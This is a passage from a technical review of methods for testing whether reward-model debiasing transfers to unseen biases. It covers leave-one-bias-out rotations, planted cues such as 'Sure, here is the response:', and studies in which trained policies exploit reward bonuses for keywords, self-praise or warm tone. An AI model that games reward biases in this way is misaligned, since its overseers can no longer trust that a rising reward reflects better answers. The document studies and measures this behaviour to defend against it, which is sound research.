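Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had already trained GPT-3.5 on one bias and tested it on others in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They recorded the model's reasoning on an ordinary question, added a user's suggestion that a randomly chosen option was correct, and fine-tuned the model to produce its original reasoning anyway. Because this trains only for consistency, it doesn't require correct answers. They randomised the suggestion so that the model would learn to ignore it rather than oppose it, which is also why Wang, Zhao and colleagues later balanced theirs.

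The measure for most biases was how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when the prompt steered it there. For the trained bias, this excess fell by 86% on new tasks. The results for the eight withheld biases varied widely:

| Withheld bias | What sways the model | Before (%) | After (%) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong few-shot | An example with a wrong label | 36 | 10 | 0.29 |
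| Are you sure? | A user questioning a right answer | 50 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Squares | A symbol that marked right answers in the examples | 52 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Distractor fact | Trivia about one option | 14 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | The outcome of a bet, not its expected value | 34 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Post hoc | A wrong answer already attributed to the model | 33 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument | Reasoning for a wrong answer | 67 | 59 | 0.89 |
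| Position | The order of two answers | 51 | 49 | 0.95 |

The average on the withheld biases fell from 43% to 27%, a relative reduction of 37%. Part of this was a side effect of fine-tuning, because the average also fell to 38% for a control model trained on its own answers to unmodified questions. Varying the training cues also helped. The main model was trained on 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, and when only one wording was used, the reduction was 20%.

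Chua and colleagues found no obvious pattern in which biases the training transferred to. Transfer to position bias was again the weakest, perhaps because there is no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. The training also did not make the model more consistent when questions were merely reworded.

### A detector trained on four biases together

*Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, introduces the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. Its abstract makes the broader claim of "strong generalization across biases and domains". The detector reads a judge's verdict along with the question and answers, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If it is, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or a set limit is reached.

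To train it, the researchers had a stronger reasoning model analyse verdicts, and they kept about 1,670 analyses whose conclusions matched the known labels. Averaged over eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter version raised accuracy by 37.2 points on length, 9.9 on bandwagon and 8.5 on sentiment. It also raised the judges' consistency by 7.2 points when the answers swapped places.

The training examples covered all four biases, so none of this is evidence that the detector generalises to a new one. The researchers also tested the detector on two outside benchmarks, but only for length and bandwagon bias. The largest detector raised average accuracy on these benchmarks by 4.6 to 11.1 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version raised it by only 1.0 to 2.1. These results support the claim of generalisation to new domains much better than the claim of generalisation to new biases. Yin and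 colleagues' mixed results on three untrained biases are better evidence about new biases.

The detector experiments include a useful check for shortcuts. In the training data, the cue favoured the wrong answer, so the researchers built one test set in which the longer answer was always right and another in which the majority's answer was. A detector trained on labels alone misclassified most of these examples, and its accuracy on the length set fell to zero. The version trained on written analyses remained accurate. The same test could be used on any debiased reward model, and it would have made the JudgeBiasBench results easier to interpret.

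### The leave-one-bias-out procedure

A more systematic test gives every family a turn as the unknown bias:

1. Fix the families before any training, using criteria like those in the previous section.
2. Withhold one family. Remove its examples from the training data, and check the remaining examples for traces of it. This check would have caught the expert-opinion wording in the bandwagon templates.
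3. Debias the reward model on the remaining families, and choose every setting on those families alone. Settings chosen on the withheld biases would leak information about them.
4. Test once on the withheld family. If the result is disappointing, changing the method and testing again would turn that family into a target.
5. Return to the original reward model, withhold the next family and repeat until each has had its turn.

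An additional run with every family included is worthwhile because it shows how well the method can do on a bias it was trained on. Six families then require seven training runs, or 21 with three random seeds. The runs should all use the same amount of training data. Otherwise, the method could do worse on a withheld family simply because it had fewer examples to learn from.

### The transfer ratio

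These runs make it possible to ask how much of a method's benefit survives when it hasn't seen the bias. Let G be the size of a bias on some fixed measure, such as the difference in accuracy between pairs where the cue favours the right answer and pairs where it favours the wrong one. For each family, the transfer ratio is

$$T = \frac{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{withheld}}}{G_{\text{original}} - G_{\text{included}}}$$

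In an invented example, the original gap is 20 points, and it falls to 4 when training includes the family and to 15 when training leaves it out. The ratio is (20 − 15)/(20 − 4) = 5/16, or about 0.31, so slightly less than a third of the benefit carries over. A ratio of 1 means the method works equally well whether or not training includes the bias, 0 means no transfer, and a negative value means the withheld bias got worse.

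One refinement is to measure from the gap of a control model, like the one Chua and colleagues used. Suppose that fine-tuning on ordinary data, with no debiasing, would have reduced the gap in the example from 20 to 17. Measured from 17, the ratio is 2/13, or about 0.15. More than half of the apparent transfer would then have come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than from the debiasing method.

The ratio needs to appear alongside the gaps. If a gap of 20 falls to 18 with the family included and 17 with it withheld, the ratio of 1.5 looks impressive, but the method hardly works in either case. A gap can also change sign, as when a reward model that favoured long answers starts to penalise them. Using the absolute size of the gap stops overcorrection from counting as success.

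Neither single-bias experiment provides a transfer ratio. Dividing Chua and colleagues' 37% by their 86% does not give one, because the figures describe different biases, and some biases are harder to remove than others even with direct training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues would have had to train on authority, distraction and position in further runs to calculate one.

### The worst family and the number of families

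An average transfer ratio can hide a serious failure. Suppose a method scores 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.1 on five bias families. The mean is 0.5, but the negative score means that one bias has become slightly stronger. A policy trained on the reward model tends to exploit whichever bias increases its reward most, so one bias left intact may do more damage than the average suggests. Reports should therefore give the lowest ratio, preferably with its uncertainty, as well as the mean. The uncertainty matters because the lowest of several noisy results tends to look worse than it is.

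The mean is uncertain too, and adding test examples does little to help. If the true ratios vary between families with variance τ², and measurement noise has variance σ² per example, then with K families and n examples in each the variance of the mean is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

More examples shrink only the second term. Chua and colleagues' results show how much the first can matter. Their margin of error for the average rate of biased answers after training is 1.8 points, but it is calculated with the questions as the sample and the eight biases as fixed. If we treat the biases as the sample instead, the remaining shares for the eight biases in the table average 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.38 to 0.81. The average reduction on other biases of this kind could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 62%. Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes that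 the eight biases are independent draws from the biases that matter, and two of them involve misleading patterns in worked examples.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues ran EIT with three random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.6 points. This is good evidence that the results for the three biases they tested are repeatable, but not that a fourth bias would give similar results.

A full rotation is better than a single split, whose result depends on which bias is used for training. Training on bandwagon cues might reduce distraction bias much more than training on distraction cues would reduce bandwagon bias, and an experiment in one direction can't reveal the difference. Researchers could also try several splits and publish the most flattering one. A rotation removes that choice. It is also closer to practice, because a developer would normally train on every known bias. Experiments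 with a single training bias may therefore understate what a method can do. However, the rotation's runs share most of their training data, so their results are not fully independent and the usual formulas for uncertainty are only approximate.

### No full rotation for reward models so far

A brief literature search found no reward model study that runs the full rotation, though one may exist. The closest candidates test something else. Fein and colleagues report "out-of-distribution" results, but these are for the corrected bias on new data. For instance, their length correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 on new mathematics questions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives separate results for each bias it corrects. It also suggests that corrections for different biases may interact,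 which is another reason to test them in different combinations.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) is closer in spirit. Its method starts from 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, generates explanations for the scores and distils them into six suspected biases. The researchers then fine-tuned three reward models against these biases, and all three improved on JudgeBiasBench and on another benchmark, RewardHackBench. But an overall improvement could come entirely from benchmark biases that match the six. Showing transfer would require improvement on the biases that don't match them as well.

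A partial version of the test would take little compute. Bharadwaj and colleagues appear to have fine-tuned a separate reward model for each of their five biases before trying several together. Testing each model on the other four biases would give 20 measurements of transfer without further training, and the five results on the trained biases would be the denominators of the transfer ratios.

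## Planting a false cue in the training data: the RRM test

Leave-one-bias-out suits methods that train on a list of named biases. Other methods have no such list, so researchers need another way to test them on a bias they were not designed for. They can plant one by attaching a meaningless cue to some of the preferred answers in the training data, then check whether the trained reward model rewards the cue. Because the form and strength of a planted bias are known, unlike those of a natural one, it is also useful for checking tools that search for biases, as a later section describes.

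In *RRM* ("robust reward model"), Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on a method that doesn't specify which bias to remove.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why one answer might be preferred to another. It may suit the prompt better, or it may have what they call artifacts, which are features unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock phrase. In ordinary training data both answers address the prompt, so a reward model can do fairly well by rewarding artifacts and making little use of the prompt.

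RRM mixes in answers from other prompts. For each training pair, it draws two other pairs at random, which gives two answers written for the prompt and four borrowed ones. Six answers make 15 pairs: the original and 14 new ones. The labels follow three rules:

- If both answers belong to the prompt, the original preference stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if it lost its original comparison.
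- If neither belongs to the prompt, the result is a tie.

The second rule is essentially the random pairing that Singhal and colleagues tried, with ties added. Suppose the prompt asks for a pasta recipe, and the two borrowed answers explain tax returns and black holes. Neither answers the prompt, so a reward model that prefers one must be responding to something other than the prompt.

Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach the model much. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. A tie is labeled 0.5, so it was kept if the ordinary model gave either answer at least a 70% chance. The final training set had 2.4 million examples.

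The reward models, built on Gemma-2-9b-it, read both answers together and predict which is better, instead of scoring each separately. On RewardBench, the augmentation raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on the reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

### The planted phrase

Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of each preferred answer with probability 0.1 and left the rejected answers unchanged. They then trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM on the altered data.

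To see whether the models had learned to reward the phrase, the researchers ran best-of-8 and best-of-64 on prompts from AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. They added the phrase to each sampled answer with probability 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, and measured how often the winning answer contained the phrase.

RRM was less drawn to the phrase than the ordinary model. The paper presents the results as graphs and describes RRM as "more robust", without stating the values, so the direction is clear but the size of the effect is not. Two limits help to interpret results like these. If a fraction p of the answers carry the phrase, a reward model that ignores it should pick it in about a fraction p of cases. One that always puts the phrase first will pick it whenever any of the N answers has it, which happens with probability

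$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With p at 0.05, the upper limit is 34% for best-of-8 and 96% for best-of-64, compared with 5% for an indifferent model. With p at 0.5, the upper limit is nearly 100% for both values of N, compared with 50% for an indifferent model. The low rates therefore leave much more room to see how strong the preference is.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues put 10% of the preferred answers in bold and separately added an emoji to 10%. They tested only the emoji, and RRM was again the more robust model.

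None of these cues was strictly a held-out bias, because the method's designers clearly had them in mind, even though the method uses no information about them. The paper gives "Sure, here is the response:" as an example of the artifacts its framework covers, and uses bold type to illustrate how the augmentation works.

### How strong the plant is

In 10% of the training pairs, the phrase correctly indicates which response is preferred, and it is never wrong. Choosing by the phrase in those pairs and guessing at random in the rest would be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found a similar accuracy, 55.7%, for always choosing the longer answer in WebGPT.

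The two cues are much less alike than these figures suggest, because length is a weak hint in nearly every pair and the phrase is a perfect hint in a few. Suppose the phrase appears independently on a fraction a of preferred answers and a fraction b of rejected ones. The rule is then right with probability ½ + (a − b)/2, and the bonus for the phrase that minimises the training loss is

$$w^* = \log\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}$$

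This holds however well the model judges quality. The experimenters look only at the label when they insert the phrase, so it provides the same evidence whatever the answers contain. With a at 10%, the plant weakens as follows:

| Rejected answers with the phrase | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy where only one answer has the phrase | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 100% | No limit |
| 1% | 54.5% | 91.7% | 2.40 |
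| 5% | 52.5% | 67.9% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Adding the phrase to just 1% of rejected answers hardly affects the rule's overall accuracy, but it means that raising the bonus for the phrase lowers the loss only up to a point. In Liu and colleagues' version, a larger bonus always lowers the loss, so the bonus stays finite only because training stops.

By the same calculation, the best bonus for the longer answer in WebGPT is only about 0.23. A planted phrase with similar reliability could appear in 30% of preferred answers and 25% of rejected ones. In pairs where only one answer has the phrase, that answer would be the preferred one 56% of the time, and the best bonus would be 0.25.

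This weaker bias might be harder for RRM to correct. A bonus of 0.25 turns a tie into a 56% preference, which misses the label by only 0.06. That is below the filter's threshold of 0.2, so the filter would discard the tie unless something else about the answers had also misled the ordinary model. A test with a perfect cue can't reveal this weakness, because a large bonus pushes the error well above the threshold.

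### Whether the augmentation removes the cue by construction

The phrase doesn't depend on the prompt, so answers borrowed from other prompts can contain it too. The table below gives the expected number of pairs, per original pair, in which exactly one answer has the phrase. These numbers are calculated without the filter, and each tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Phrase on the winning side | Phrase on the losing side |
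|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| One borrowed answer | 8 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Two borrowed answers (ties) | 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Total | 15 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The phrase is now on the winning side 53% of the time instead of 100%. A model that scored answers only by adding a fixed bonus for the phrase would do best with a bonus of about 0.14. The filter probably helps further. The ordinary model has learned to reward the phrase, so it misjudges the ties in which only one answer has it, and the filter keeps those ties.

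The augmentation therefore removes most of the correlation from the full dataset. But it leaves the original pairs unchanged, and in those the phrase still perfectly predicts which answer is preferred. A reward model can recognise these pairs because both answers fit the prompt. It could learn to reward the phrase only in on-topic answers, which would lower its loss on the original pairs without raising it on the others. A policy's answers are nearly always on topic, so the bias would remain in the answers where it does harm.

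Liu and colleagues offer a proof that training on the original and added pairs leaves no causal link from artifacts to preferences. However, the proof relies on a contradiction with the added pairs and doesn't rule out that artifacts affect preferences only when both answers are on topic. The planted test suggests that the model at least partly learns the simpler rule of ignoring the phrase everywhere. This evidence is useful, but it comes from an experiment with a phrase and an emoji, and the design of the augmentation doesn't guarantee that a model will learn this rule.

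Most of the reduction in the phrase's bonus probably comes from the ties. Once a model can spot an off-topic answer, the pairs with one borrowed answer are easy to rank, so they do little more to reduce the bonus. Liu and colleagues also trained a version without ties, and the resulting policy was about as good. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 51.7%, compared with 52.5% with ties. They don't report how that version did on the planted test, where a difference would be most likely.

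### Cues that depend on the prompt

A harder test would make the cue's meaning depend on the prompt's topic. For example, the experimenters could add the phrase to 10% of preferred answers on medical prompts and to 10% of rejected answers on an equal number of other prompts. A model that always favored the phrase would do no better than guessing, and an audit that averaged over all prompts might find no bias. But a model that also used the topic could get 55% of pairs right, even if it guessed whenever the phrase was absent.

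RRM would offer some protection against this planted cue, because answers borrowed from other prompts would bring the phrase into pairs labeled as ties on medical prompts. But RRM's framework counts any preference that depends on the prompt as a legitimate signal, so it gives no principled reason to remove this one.

A cue that links an answer to its own prompt would be even harder for RRM to correct. Suppose 10% of preferred answers open by repeating the user's question. A borrowed answer that does this repeats the question from a different prompt, so the ties contain no examples of the cue and cannot correct it. In the eight pairs with one borrowed answer, the cue appears only in the winning answer, an expected 0.4 times per original pair. The augmentation would therefore add evidence for the cue, and RRM might strengthen the bias.

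Sycophancy also depends on the prompt, since an answer about black holes can't agree with a user's opinion about pasta. RRM's success with a stock phrase is therefore very weak evidence that it would reduce sycophancy.

### A planted "Yes, you are right."

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, planted a cue that does involve the user's opinion. Each prompt contained a question and the user's tentative answer, which was either right or wrong. The preferred response always gave the correct answer. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response with probability 0.8 when the user was right, and to the rejected response with probability 0.2 when the user was wrong.

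If guesses are right half the time, following the phrase when it appears and guessing otherwise gives the correct choice in 65% of the training pairs. In the test sets, the first probability falls in steps from 0.8 to 0.1, and the second rises to match. When the first probability is 0.1, the same rule is correct in only 30% of pairs.

For their second planted cue, they used shoe reviews, which the reward model had to label as positive or negative. In training, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The test sets weakened this pattern and finally reversed it. This cue is subtler than a fixed phrase because reviewers can mention colour in many ways.

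Their method, CARD, compresses each text into two groups of hidden variables. It pushes one group to be statistically independent of a label for the bias, and the reward model sees only that group. Ng and colleagues report worst-case accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across the test sets:

| Reward model | Sycophancy (%) | Colour and size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| CRM, an earlier debiasing method | 54 | 34 |
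| CARD | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

CARD had the highest worst-case accuracy on both planted cues, but random scores also beat the ordinary model on both. A method can therefore improve its worst-case accuracy just by learning less from the data, so a second measure is needed alongside it.

For sycophancy, Ng and colleagues trained an unbiased reward model for comparison, using the same data without the phrase. CARD's performance stayed within 0.05 of this model's on every test set, whereas the ordinary model's was more than 0.15 away on some. This comparison is much more informative than one with the ordinary model alone. It also suggests that the task was hard for models of this size, because the unbiased model can't have scored much above 68% on the test set where CARD scored 63%.

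Much of CARD's gain on the reviews may not come from removing the bias. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 29 points higher than the ordinary model's. A reward model trained on both groups of variables, including the group that carries the bias, reached 55%, which was 24 points higher than the ordinary model. Dropping the biased group added the other five points, though it also cut a separate measure of reliance on the concept from 0.42 to 0.15.

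CARD received a label for the bias in both experiments, so both were target biases. Ng and colleagues also prove that CARD does not need the label under certain conditions, but they did not test the label-free version on text. The most important conditions are that every annotator responds to all the legitimate features and that no spurious feature influences every annotator. Length would violate the second condition if every annotator had some preference for longer answers.

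### Ties that isolate the cue

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) also train on ties but construct them differently. They copy a preferred answer, change only the spurious feature, and label one of the two versions as better at random. For their language model experiments they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the change in the policy's log-probabilities as an implicit reward.

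If the model's rewards for the two versions differ by m, the average loss on the tie changes with m at the rate

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

This is 0.05 when m is 0.2 and 0.48 when m is 4, so a tie has the most effect when the model strongly prefers one of two equally good answers. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest differences. RRM's filter works similarly, since an error of 0.2 on a tie corresponds to a difference of about 0.85.

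They planted cues in two tasks. In the first, a model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and some random noise determine which is better, but seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size and the age of the building, usually look more impressive for the better hotel. In the second, the safe response to a prompt is always the preferred one, and it usually contains more blue diamond emojis. Choosing the response with more diamonds is right in 97.5% of training pairs, so this cue is far stronger than Liu and colleagues' phrase.

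Without ties, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters chose the better hotel in 97.8% of test pairs when the irrelevant details followed the training pattern. Accuracy fell to 73.4% when the details were uninformative and to 30.5% when the pattern was reversed. Adding ties helped in both tasks:

| Ties added | Hotels, cue uninformative (%) | Hotels, cue reversed (%) | Emojis, cue uninformative (%) | Emojis, cue reversed (%) |
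|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 85.7 | 74.6 | 77.5 | 59.3 |
| 500 with the largest differences | 92.9 | 92.1 | 81.3 | 68.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 75.5 |

The tests with an uninformative cue help detect overcorrection, since avoiding diamonds would improve a model's score only on the reversed pattern. The emoji bias was weaker after training but still present. Even with all 2,000 ties, the model scored 92.6% when the diamonds followed the training pattern, 17.1 points more than when the pattern was reversed.

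Moya and colleagues also measured how much the model's reward differed between two equally good versions of an answer, using 1,000 answers that they kept out of training and selection. For hotels, the typical difference (the root mean square) fell from 5.2 to 0.7. But the researchers created the altered versions the same way as the training ties, by swapping the same seven hotel details or removing the same diamonds. The accuracy tests varied these features too, so all the results concern new examples of a bias that the training targeted. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that building useful ties for an unknown spurious feature is an open problem.

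The hotel task could easily provide a harder test if the ties varied six of the seven details and left out one, such as lobby size. All seven details move together in 85% of training cases, so a model that stopped relying on the other six could get nearly the same information from lobby size. The test would show whether the ties reduce reliance on irrelevant details in general or shift it to the one they left out.

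A further experiment shows why accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether a model has become less biased. When Moya and colleagues added all the ties to a model that had already learned the bias, instead of starting afresh, accuracy with uninformative hotel details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the typical difference between equally good hotels grew slightly, from 5.2 to 5.7.

### Choosing a better plant

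A fixed phrase or emoji is easy for a reward model to learn, and perhaps also easy to unlearn. A confident tone takes many forms, so it would imitate a natural bias more closely. Experimenters could plant it by having a language model rewrite some preferred answers to sound more certain. But the ordinary reward model may never learn such a subtle cue, and then any debiasing method will appear to succeed. Experimenters should therefore first confirm that the ordinary model rewards the cue.

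Liu and colleagues add their phrase to preferred answers at random, whereas natural cues such as length often accompany better content. A harder test would add the phrase more often to better answers, for instance to 20% of the most detailed preferred answers and 5% of the others.

Testing with a worthless cue also can't show whether a method removes too much. RRM labels any two borrowed answers as a tie, even if one is safe and the other harmful, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could cause unwanted behaviour. Experimenters could therefore pair the worthless cue with a feature that is valuable on any prompt, such as correct spelling. A good method would remove the cue's effect on the reward but keep the reward for correct spelling.

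Designers naturally think of cues that fit their own account of the problem, as Liu and colleagues did. It would be better for outsiders to choose several cues of different kinds after the designers have fixed the method and its settings. The next section includes a test of RRM on a cue that other researchers picked.

RRM's planted test compares two reward models trained on the altered data, so it can show that RRM is less biased than the ordinary model but not how close it comes to having no bias. A third model, trained on the original data, would provide that reference point. In an invented example, 10% of the answers contain the planted phrase, and best-of-8 selects one of them 50% of the time with the ordinary model, 20% with RRM and 8% with the third model. RRM has then removed (50 − 20)/(50 − 8), or about 71%, of the planted preference. Using 10% as the target instead of 8% would give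 75%, but that assumes the phrase has no effect on an unbiased model's scores, when it might slightly lower them.

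## Following planted biases into the trained policy

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested RRM with a cue that its designers had not chosen, the word "AI", and trained a policy on the reward model. They did the same for InfoRM and WARM, which also don't specify which bias to remove.

### A keyword that accompanies better answers

The preference data strongly favoured answers containing the keyword "AI". For each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the chosen answer contained the keyword in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. A rule that chose the answer with the keyword, and guessed when both or neither had it, would be right 70.5% of the time, compared with 55% for Liu and colleagues' phrase.

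Liu and colleagues added that phrase to preferred answers at random, but the keyword appeared in answers that were better, and GPT-4.1 seems to have preferred them for their quality. When GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it chose the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. A reward model that judged quality well would therefore gain little from relying on the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues trained InfoRM, WARM and an ordinary reward model on this data, and RRM on an augmented version of it. They also tested four published reward models unconnected to the data. To isolate the effect of the keyword, they used counterfactual pairs for 1,000 new prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a neutral answer and a similar one that mentioned AI frequently. Separately, they scored answers sampled from a policy whose answers were much better when they contained the keyword.

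| Reward model | Trained on the keyword data | Keyword version preferred (%) | Score gap, matched pairs | Score gap, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 76.9 | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| InfoRM | Yes | 87.0 | +0.60 | +5.24 |
| WARM | Yes | 96.8 | +0.64 | +4.74 |
| RRM | Yes, augmented | 62.6 | +0.27 | +5.08 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | No | 24.2 | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | No | 13.8 | −0.03 | +0.09 |
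| URM | No | 12.9 | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | No | 30.3 | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The gaps are the average score with the keyword minus the average score without it. Each model has its own scale, so the gaps are best compared within a row.

All three robust models favoured the keyword version, two of them more often than the ordinary model did. RRM did best, choosing it 62.6% of the time against the ordinary model's 76.9%. The target should be below 50%, though, because inserting "AI" everywhere usually makes an answer slightly worse. GPT-4.1, which supplied the labels, chose the keyword version about 20.6% of the time. Relative to that figure, RRM removed about a quarter of the ordinary model's excess preference, (76.9 − 62.6)/(76.9 − 20.6).

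### Why the robust models kept the keyword

The results are less surprising in view of what each method is built to remove. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train a reward model to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where X is the prompt and answers, S is the model's internal representation, Y is the preference label and I measures shared information. The first term rewards the model for keeping information that predicts the label, and the second charges it for keeping anything else. The keyword predicts the label, so the objective gives the model a reason to keep it. A single word may even be cheaper to represent than quality, which could explain why InfoRM preferred the keyword more often than the ordinary model did.

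*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same starting point, with different settings and data orders, and averages their weights. The paper explains the benefit with a simplified model in which each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the runs' predictions gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A quirk that one run in five learns therefore shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04, but a feature that every run learns stays at 1. All the runs see the same preference data, so they probably all learn the keyword. Averaging also cancels some of the random differences between runs, which may be why WARM's preference was so consistent even though its average score gap was close to the ordinary model's.

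Both methods had done well in their designers' own tests with 25% of the training labels corrupted. Those tests measure resistance to noise. Labels swapped at random make the data less reliable, but unlike a planted bias, they don't consistently favour any feature.

RRM's augmentation weakened the keyword's link with the labels but did not remove it. The keyword appeared only in the winning answer in 10.3% of the augmented pairs and only in the losing answer in 4.1%. Among non-tied pairs where only one answer had the keyword, that answer won 72% of the time, down from 99.7% in the original data.

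These explanations follow from the design of the methods, and Hahm and colleagues did not test them separately. Repeating the experiment with the keyword equally common in good and bad answers, but still tied to the label, would help show how much of the failure comes from the keyword's link with quality.

### When a reward model without the bias still picks the keyword

The four external reward models preferred answers without the keyword in matched pairs, yet best-of-N with these models still selected more answers containing it as N grew. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to better writing in the policy's answers that contained the keyword. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, scored answers about 4.5 points lower with the keyword in matched pairs, but scored the sampled answers that contained it 31 points higher on average. If the keyword lowered scores by the same amount in both settings,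 the better content raised them by about 35.6 points.

With the ordinary reward model trained on the keyword data, the share of selected answers containing the keyword rose from 20% with one sample to 60% with 16. But the same comparison shows that the keyword itself added only 0.61 points in matched pairs, about 7% of the 8.48-point gap between sampled answers. For the three robust models trained on that data, the keyword accounted for 5% to 14% of the gap. Most of the rise would probably have occurred without any keyword bias.

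Hahm and colleagues attribute the robust models' nearly identical best-of-N results to a shared preference for biased answers. The score gaps suggest that this preference was mainly for quality. In a control experiment where answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the keyword rate did not rise with N. With even a small difference in quality, it did rise, from 11.0% to 33.2%.

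A more informative test starts from a policy whose answers with the keyword are no better than the rest. Hahm and colleagues prepared two such policies by fine-tuning small models on ordinary chat data. Best-of-N with SARM slightly lowered the keyword rate in both, which suggests that the keyword was no longer associated with quality. They then trained the policies with PPO, using ordinary reward models that had learned from the keyword data. At their highest win rates, the Qwen3-4B policy used the keyword in 21.4% of answers, up from 10.0%, and the Llama-3.2-3B policy used it in 15.0%, up from 11.0%. This is much better evidence than the original experiment that the reward model's own bias reaches the policy, though the effect is far smaller. This version of the test did not include InfoRM, WARM or RRM.

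PPO with the original policy produced larger differences between methods than best-of-N did:

| Reward model | Highest keyword rate (%) | Win rate against the starting policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100 | Above 90 |
| RRM | 67 | 70 |
| InfoRM | 59 | 64 |

Training with the ordinary reward model also raised the keyword rate from 19.4% to 100%. InfoRM favored the keyword more strongly than RRM did in matched pairs, but its policy used the keyword less, so the audit did not predict how the policies would rank on keyword use.

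Hahm and colleagues describe the lower rates as a trade-off, because the InfoRM and RRM policies also improved less. A policy that has learned less from its reward will tend to have learned less of the bias too, so comparing policies at the same win rate would be fairer. If the ordinary model's policy also used the keyword in 59% of answers when its win rate was 64%, InfoRM would have slowed training without making the policy any less biased.

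### A bonus of known size

In the keyword experiment, the size of the bias depends on what each reward model happened to learn. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by adding the bias directly to the reward. In rubric-based training, a language model acting as judge scores each answer against written criteria, taking the place of a reward model. The researchers used

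$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if a second judge finds the chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus. "Clean" means only that the score has no added bonus, since the first judge may have biases of its own. Its scores differed from those of two human raters by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

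They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, and rewarded one of four features in each run. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step at which both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed their thresholds. The table gives the most common result over 12 pairs of thresholds and the full range.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Range | Odds ratio |
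|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm tone | Not exploited | – | – |
| Health | Warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Health | Fixed format | Not exploited | – | – |

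All eight runs had the same bonus, but exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, and two policies never exploited it. A researcher who stopped training at step 200 would have found only three of the eight biases. If a trained policy doesn't show a behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that the reward lacks the corresponding bias.

Wang, Hao and colleagues link the timing to how often the feature accompanied good answers early in training. They use an odds ratio, which compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so training for quality initially worked against it. Within each task, a lower ratio always went with a later onset. The pattern is plausible but rests on six runs, and the ratio for format changed with the measurement window, from 1.01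 over the first 30 steps to 0.86 over the first 60.

Exploitation should also depend on how often the policy produces the feature by chance, and the researchers suggest that rarity explains the two runs without exploitation. Their training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones, so the bonus has no effect until at least one answer has the feature. If one answer in a thousand has it and the policy writes eight answers per prompt, fewer than 1% of prompts give the policy any chance to learn about the bonus.

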